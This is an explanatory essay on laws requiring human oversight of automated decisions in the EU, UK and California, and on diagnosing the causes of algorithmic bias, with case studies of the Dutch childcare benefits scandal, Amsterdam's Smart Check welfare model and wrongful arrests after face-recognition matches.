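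According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Someone who suspects discrimination needs an explanation of the score. Without this ruling, nobody would have had to give OQ one, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing.

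The court did not quantify "strongly". Its reasoning also concerned a case with three parties, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an employer whose staff rely on the employer's own software. The judgment left the German court to decide whether German law authorised credit scores with adequate safeguards, rather than banning them.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22 and came fully into force in February 2026. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may generally make such decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

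*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains what makes human review "meaningful". The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. The review must happen before each decision takes effect. In one example that meets the standard, a human resources manager reviews an employee's attendance data before issuing a warning prompted by the clocking-in system.

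If an organisation lets an AI decide the cases in which the AI's confidence is highest and sends the rest to people, the AI's decisions are solely automated even if staff spot-check a sample of them. A British organisation could still work this way if it provided the safeguards, but one in the EU would need an exception under Article 22.

The draft also excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A scheme like Robodebt would be harder to classify, because it applied a fixed rule but used it to calculate what a particular person owed.

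Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in August and that courts will have to take the later statutory code into account. Ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement such involvement inconsistently.

### What the AI Act requires

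The EU's AI Act also covers systems that only advise a human decision-maker. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to:

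- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop the system safely.

The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, has separate duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and tell people when a system covered by the Act's list of high-risk uses helps make decisions about them. But the deployer can organise its own resources as it chooses, and neither article specifies how long a reviewer should have for each case.

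Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of that choice. The Act requires only that reviewers be able to stay aware of the bias, and in experiments people who had received a warning still adopted an AI's errors. The Act also doesn't mention selective adherence. A reviewer could be careful about over-reliance in general and still accept wrong flags more readily for one ethnic group than for another.

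Responsibility for preventing automation bias is also hard to divide, because the provider designs the screen but the deployer sets the workload and decides whether reviewers learn of their mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there is no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when a reviewer recognises automation bias, so compliance will be hard to test.

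The most concrete rule in Article 14 concerns systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer accepts 60 percent of wrong matches. If their judgements are independent, both will accept 36 percent. If the second always agrees with the first, both will accept 60 percent. The real figure is probably in between, because two people may find the same faces hard to tell apart. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, asylum and border control uses from the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in those settings.

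None of these duties applies yet. Those for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page. The European Commission had cited delays in appointing national authorities and a lack of technical standards as reasons for postponing them.

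### What "corroborate" means in California

California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described SB 947 as the first law of its kind in the United States.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system (ADS) for these decisions. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision, but the law doesn't define "primarily". The reviewer can use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.

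The "or" makes this a weak check. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for taking long breaks, when her scanner had actually kept losing its signal. A reviewer who opens the scanner log will find the same gaps and can corroborate the decision, while one who talks to the worker's supervisor might discover the fault. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required "an independent investigation", but the final law does not.

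Corroboration can also fail to reveal that the software has the wrong objective. If the software rates workers by parcels packed per hour, and older workers usually get the heavier parcels, accurate records will confirm their low scores. The employer must not use an output that the reviewer finds "misleading", but the reviewer would have to know that older workers usually get heavier parcels to see that the scores are misleading.

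The law's rules on proof are stronger. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Employees are also entitled to a written notice and, on request, a description of the data about them. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation, and CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

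### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that laws of this kind demand something people often can't do. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None defined "meaningful" precisely, but they suggested that reviewers should understand the system, be free to disagree with it and weigh other evidence.

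Green objects that officials in high-stakes settings are usually already free to disagree, and often use that freedom badly. Explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He concludes that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. Later evidence is more mixed, since the randomised trial in child protection found that social workers with a risk score made better decisions. But the trial covered one tool in one county, so it doesn't justify assuming that review works in general.

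Some official guidance that Green examined treats a decision as automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. This can lead reviewers to override correct decisions. Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer overrides ten to show independence. At most five of those overrides can be correct, so at least five introduce errors. A reviewer who overrides only five might have caught every error or none.

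Green also criticizes human review for protecting the people who chose the system from blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief said, "What failed was a horrible investigation." The companies behind the technology also blamed the officers. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated better, but the officers had not decided to use the system. The chief himself said it was wrong 96 percent of the time, and police used it almost exclusively on Black suspects.

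Courts can make a similar mistake. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, in which case the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to do so.

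The newer laws partly address the problem of blame. Article 26 requires the organisation to provide competent and properly supported reviewers, and SB 947 penalises the employer rather than the manager who approved the dismissal. But neither requires the organisation to show that using the system was a good idea.

### What review is for besides catching errors

A defender of these laws can reply that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. Green himself accepts that decisions involving ethics and individual circumstances need human judgement, and cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Someone about to lose a benefit may reasonably want to explain their situation to a person who can respond. This is a good argument for a hearing, but a much weaker one for having a reviewer approve files without speaking to anyone.

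Appeals also differ from routine review. The law firm Hogan Lovells distinguishes human involvement, which happens while a decision is being made, from human intervention, which comes after an automated decision. After the decision, the person affected can supply facts the system lacked, and reviewers seem most likely to correct an AI when they have such information. We can therefore learn little about appeals from experiments in which reviewers see only a file and a recommendation. But as Green notes, an appeal comes after the harm, and many people lack the knowledge or means to bring one. If those people belong disproportionately to one group, more of the errors affecting that group will go uncorrected.

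Accountability is another reason for review, since a named official can be asked to justify a decision and a model can't. That only works if the official had the time and authority to decide differently; otherwise, they just take the blame for the model's decision.

### Making an agency prove its case

Green proposes that an agency justify a high-stakes system in writing before using it, not that governments remove reviewers and let algorithms decide alone. He would rule out some uses, such as predictive policing, however accurate the system or careful the reviewer. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm counts as trustworthy if its code and data are open to inspection and rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair and that its target can be measured properly.

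| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Before using an algorithm alongside people, the agency would have to test how they perform together. Green suggests starting with members of the public in a laboratory, because these experiments are quick and harm nobody, and then testing the officials who would use the system. The agency could adopt it only if the tests showed that decisions improved and that people could do the checking expected of them. It would then keep monitoring the system, for example by comparing overrides across racial groups. None of the policies Green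 reviewed required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green models this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. Approval would make leaders answerable for the choice of system, but it wouldn't necessarily protect a minority, since a majority may support a tool whose errors harm other people.

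The proposal also sets a higher standard for algorithms than for the people they would assist. An agency could keep making biased decisions by hand without testing them, but it would need evidence before using a tool that might reduce the bias. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm needn't mean keeping the existing process, because there are other ways to reform it. That is true, but the proposal doesn't require an agency to try them. Testing officials without the tool as well would at least show how good the existing decisions are.

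The EU could require something similar without a new law. The AI Act's high-risk rules were delayed partly because the technical standards for them were missing, and those standards could define "effectively overseen" by the share of errors that reviewers catch in each group. A provider could then test its design with typical reviewers before selling the system, but each deployer would still need to repeat the test with its own staff and workload.

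## How can one tell which cause produced a biased outcome?

An investigator can ask whether the disparity would remain if one thing about the system were changed and everything else stayed the same. Someone with the model and its records can often run this experiment, but an outsider has to look for evidence of what would have happened.

### Five what-if tests

The investigator first has to choose which disparity to explain, because a system can treat a group worse by one measure and better by another. The investigator then tests for possible causes in roughly the order that people build and use a system.

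| What if… | Cause in question | Evidence needed | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| the data had been complete and accurate? | Training data | A fresh, independently checked sample, and the model retrained on it | Ask where the records came from and whom they leave out |
| the target had been closer to the real goal? | Wrong target | A separate measure of the goal, compared across groups at equal scores | Find out from manuals and contracts what the model predicts |
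| the developers had picked another equally accurate model or threshold? | Engineering choices | Alternatives tested on cases that nobody used to choose them | Request error counts by group for each version |
| a simpler rule, or nothing, had replaced the system? | Unsuitable use | Results from before the system, or from similar places without it | Work through the published rules by hand |
| the AI's recommendations had taken effect unchanged? | Human review | The recommendation, final decision and group for every case | Use court files, inquiries and interviews |

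For the last test, the investigator checks whether the gap between groups is larger or smaller in the final decisions than in the AI's recommendations.

If perfect data would remove a disparity, the data mattered, but another change might remove it too. Suresh and Guttag note that one application can have any combination of the sources of harm they identify.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

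The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. In 2013 the tax authority began using a risk model to decide which claims to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked, mainly from reports by the data protection regulator and a parliamentary committee. The authority trained the model on past applications that it had classed as correct or incorrect. The model scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and sent the highest-scoring applications to an official. A family's payments stopped as soon as its application was selected, and the official was not told why the score was high.

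The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The easiest test is to check whether the outcome would still be biased without the model. Here it would, because the repayment rules were harsh on their own. The authority could reclaim the whole benefit over a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share. Suppose two families each spend €6,000 on childcare and each forget a signature. The state covers up to 96 percent of a poor family's costs and 33.3 percent of a rich family's, so the poor family has to repay €5,760 and the rich one about €2,000. If officials had also labelled the parents as fraudsters, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence for any debt above €3,000 and refused to let them pay in instalments. Only the poor family's debt exceeds that threshold. As with Robodebt,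 a fixed rule causes the harm, and accurate records would not prevent it.

Officials also discriminated without using the model. They investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 of them, or at most 2.5 percent.

The target was wrong as well. The model estimated the risk that an application was *incorrect*, but officials could treat the people it selected as fraudsters. An application with an unsigned contract and one with an invented nursery are both incorrect, so even perfect records of incorrect applications would not have trained the model to distinguish between them. This shows that the target did not match its use, but not how much the mismatch added to the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch parents.

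The use of citizenship is well documented, but the government argued that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International replied that scoring people by whether they are Dutch is scoring them by nationality, which seems right. The regulator separately found that the authority had processed people's second nationalities in a way that was "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper", as quoted in NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

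The evidence suggests the other two causes but doesn't establish them. If officials had judged foreign parents' files more harshly in the past, the model would have learned from those judgements, but someone would have to re-examine old files from each group to show that they had. Automation bias is also plausible, since an official who doesn't know why a file scored high can't check the reason. But the authority had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, and that pressure could have made officials harsh even if they distrusted the model. To distinguish automation bias from this pressure, one would need to compare how often officials cleared files the model flagged with how often they cleared similar files that reached them some other way.

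Better data might have changed which parents the model selected, but it would not have changed what happened to a selected parent with a small mistake in the file. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), a later parliamentary inquiry, which also looked well beyond the software, found that the government had acted illegally and that politicians and the press had created hype.

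### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew this history when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications and pick out those that needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city followed nearly every recommendation for responsible AI. It consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, left out sex, nationality and age, and chose a model whose reasoning people can inspect. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each person.

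The city also let outsiders check its work. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, the city ran them, and the journalists received totals for each group. They had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the totals were enough to calculate several measures of disparity for the original model.

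| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is worse for Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality.

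To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. For example, if investigators had found problems with 50 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western ones, reweighting could count each Western problem case as 1.1 cases and each non-Western one as about 0.92. It would adjust the problem-free cases in the opposite direction, so that both groups had a problem rate of 55 percent in the weighted data. This makes the model less likely to use facts that stand in for nationality. In the city's tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

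In the summer of 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The original model had been 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Smart Check also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. In November the city announced that it was ending the project.

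The excess of flags has a likely explanation. Investigators had found problems in more than half of the training cases, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. Suppose exactly half of the training cases had problems, only 7 percent of real applicants did, and nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a real risk of about 9 percent:

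(0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096, and 0.096 ÷ 1.096 ≈ 0.09.

A random sample of ordinary applicants would have revealed this, and a higher threshold would have reduced it. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was probably too low, but doesn't think that explains the reversed bias.

Nobody has established what reversed the bias. The reweighting may have overcorrected, if the gap between groups was smaller among the new applicants than in the old investigations. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men and 18.3 percent of the women, the difference would be within the usual margin of error. If the rates were 30 and 36.6 percent, the difference would be outside it. The women's rate is 22 percent higher in both cases, so the "22 percent" is hard to interpret without the counts behind it.

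Like the model in the pilot, the caseworkers the city had tested beforehand were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. Something common to both, such as how investigators decided which flags were wrong, may have been partly responsible. The city admitted that "investigation-worthy", the label used to define errors, was open to interpretation. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants in the table, the model flagged about 530, and investigators agreed with about 353 of those flags. If the investigators were mistaken in a tenth of the cases where they agreed, the share of applicants wrongly flagged would be 21 percent instead of 18, and an audit that relies on their labels couldn't detect the difference.

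The test of removing the system does not lead to an unbiased process here, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. But caseworkers were not the only alternative. A council representing welfare recipients had called the system disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested building software to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

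Comparing the model's recommendations with people's decisions is harder. According to the Pulitzer Center account, a person reviewed each pilot application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a comparison impossible. The comparison requires people and the model to review the same applications, with their answers recorded separately.

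Smart Check therefore gives good evidence of unsuitable training data and a vague label, but it doesn't establish what caused the final bias. It also shows the limits of repairing the data alone, because the city's repair did not last. The reweighting also widened the gap between full-time parents and other people in one measure of wrongful flags. Lighthouse Reports says that narrowing one gap will "always" widen another. That claim is too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together.

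### Arrests after a face-recognition match

American police use face recognition to search for a suspect's face among millions of photographs. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and returns the people whose numbers are most similar to the suspect's. It usually returns somebody even if the suspect isn't in the database. A Florida system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If the software wrongly matched a suspect's picture with only one image in a million, a search would still produce about 38 false matches.

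In April 2026 Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), listed 14 people whom police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. She is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

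A lawsuit over another arrest shows how the error can spread. Police accused Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home, after a search that used a grainy surveillance picture. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the investigator treated the search result as near-certain and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application, including a check of number-plate records that had not found his vehicles in the area. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

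Police had also shown Dillon's photograph to a witness in a line-up. The complaint argues that a line-up can't confirm the software's match. In a fair line-up of six, a witness who is only guessing will pick an innocent suspect one time in six. But the software selected the suspect because he resembles the culprit, while police chose the other five because they resemble the suspect. An innocent suspect is therefore likely to look most like the person the witness remembers. A witness who picks him may be repeating the software's mistake rather than providing separate evidence. By the complaint's count, this happened in more than half of 15 known cases. The fifteenth case was that of Jalil Richardson, whom the Jacksonville sheriff's office held for nearly three months before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

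**Data.** Yu and Wessler report that studies have repeatedly found that facial recognition produces more false matches for people of colour, women, the young and the elderly. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) quotes a British laboratory's finding that a police search tool was, in some circumstances, more likely to mismatch Black and Asian people. Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested after a false match in the United States are Black, which is consistent with these findings but doesn't prove that the software caused the whole disparity. Police may also run more searches for Black suspects, or have more photographs of Black people on file.

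The software's target is the similarity between two pictures, which is a proxy for what police want to know, namely whether the pictures show the same person. An officer would be wrong to read a similarity score of 93 percent as a 93 percent chance that they do.

**Human review** is the best-documented cause. Fortune (2025) summarises a Washington Post investigation that found 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people on face recognition matches without other evidence. In most cases, they also failed to gather basic information such as alibis. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue a detective over such an arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing,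 and the ruling does not decide whether he is liable.

These cases establish that police skipped checks, but not how often officers defer to the software or whether they do so more for some groups. Measuring this would require the result of every search, including those in which an officer rejected a match. The Florida system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month. There have probably also been more wrongful arrests than the known cases, because authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used the software, according to Post findings reported by Biometric Update. The reporters learned this much by obtaining police records on more than 1,000 investigations.

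More varied training pictures would probably reduce false matches in the groups that now suffer most from them, but would not protect an innocent person who really looks like the suspect. Kimberlee Williams, a white woman from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Asking where she had been at the time could have prevented this without any change to the software. Detroit and Indiana now address this failure directly by barring arrests based only on a match and a photo line-up.

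### How the causes reinforce one another

A vague goal makes errors hard to see, which makes it easier to defer to the system. Jacksonville Beach's written policy describes matches as "strictly investigative leads" but, according to the Dillon complaint, doesn't specify what an officer must do to follow one up. An officer can then treat a line-up as enough follow-up. David Rocah of the ACLU of Maryland likewise calls the failures behind Kimberlee Williams's arrest "a predictable result" of the state's unwillingness to specify what further investigation a match requires.

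In the Dutch case, the vague word was "incorrect". An official who found a signature missing from a flagged file had confirmed that the application was incorrect, so the model appeared to be right. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claims often got no answer, which made it hard for them to show that the claims were correct.

Confirmations like these can then distort the data. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 30 percent of each group's applications contain a small mistake. Officials check 400 files from the first group and 200 from the second, and find 120 and 60 mistakes. If the authority records every unchecked file as correct, the first group seems to make mistakes twice as often, at 12 percent compared with 6. A model that learns from these records will again select more of the first group's files for checking. This could have happened in the Dutch case,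 because the model learned from earlier classifications and the authority automatically approved low-risk claims, but nobody has shown how large the effect was.

It rarely makes sense to ask what percentage of a bias came from the data, because fixing any one of several causes may remove all of it. Suppose face-recognition searches falsely match 10 percent of innocent people in one group and 5 percent in another, and police arrest 40 percent of those people without further checks. The wrongful arrest rates are then 4 and 2 percent. Lowering the first group's false match rate to 5 percent would close the gap, and so would properly checking every match before an arrest. But the more accurate software would still lead to the wrongful arrest of 2 percent of innocent people in each group, while proper checks would prevent nearly all wrongful arrests.
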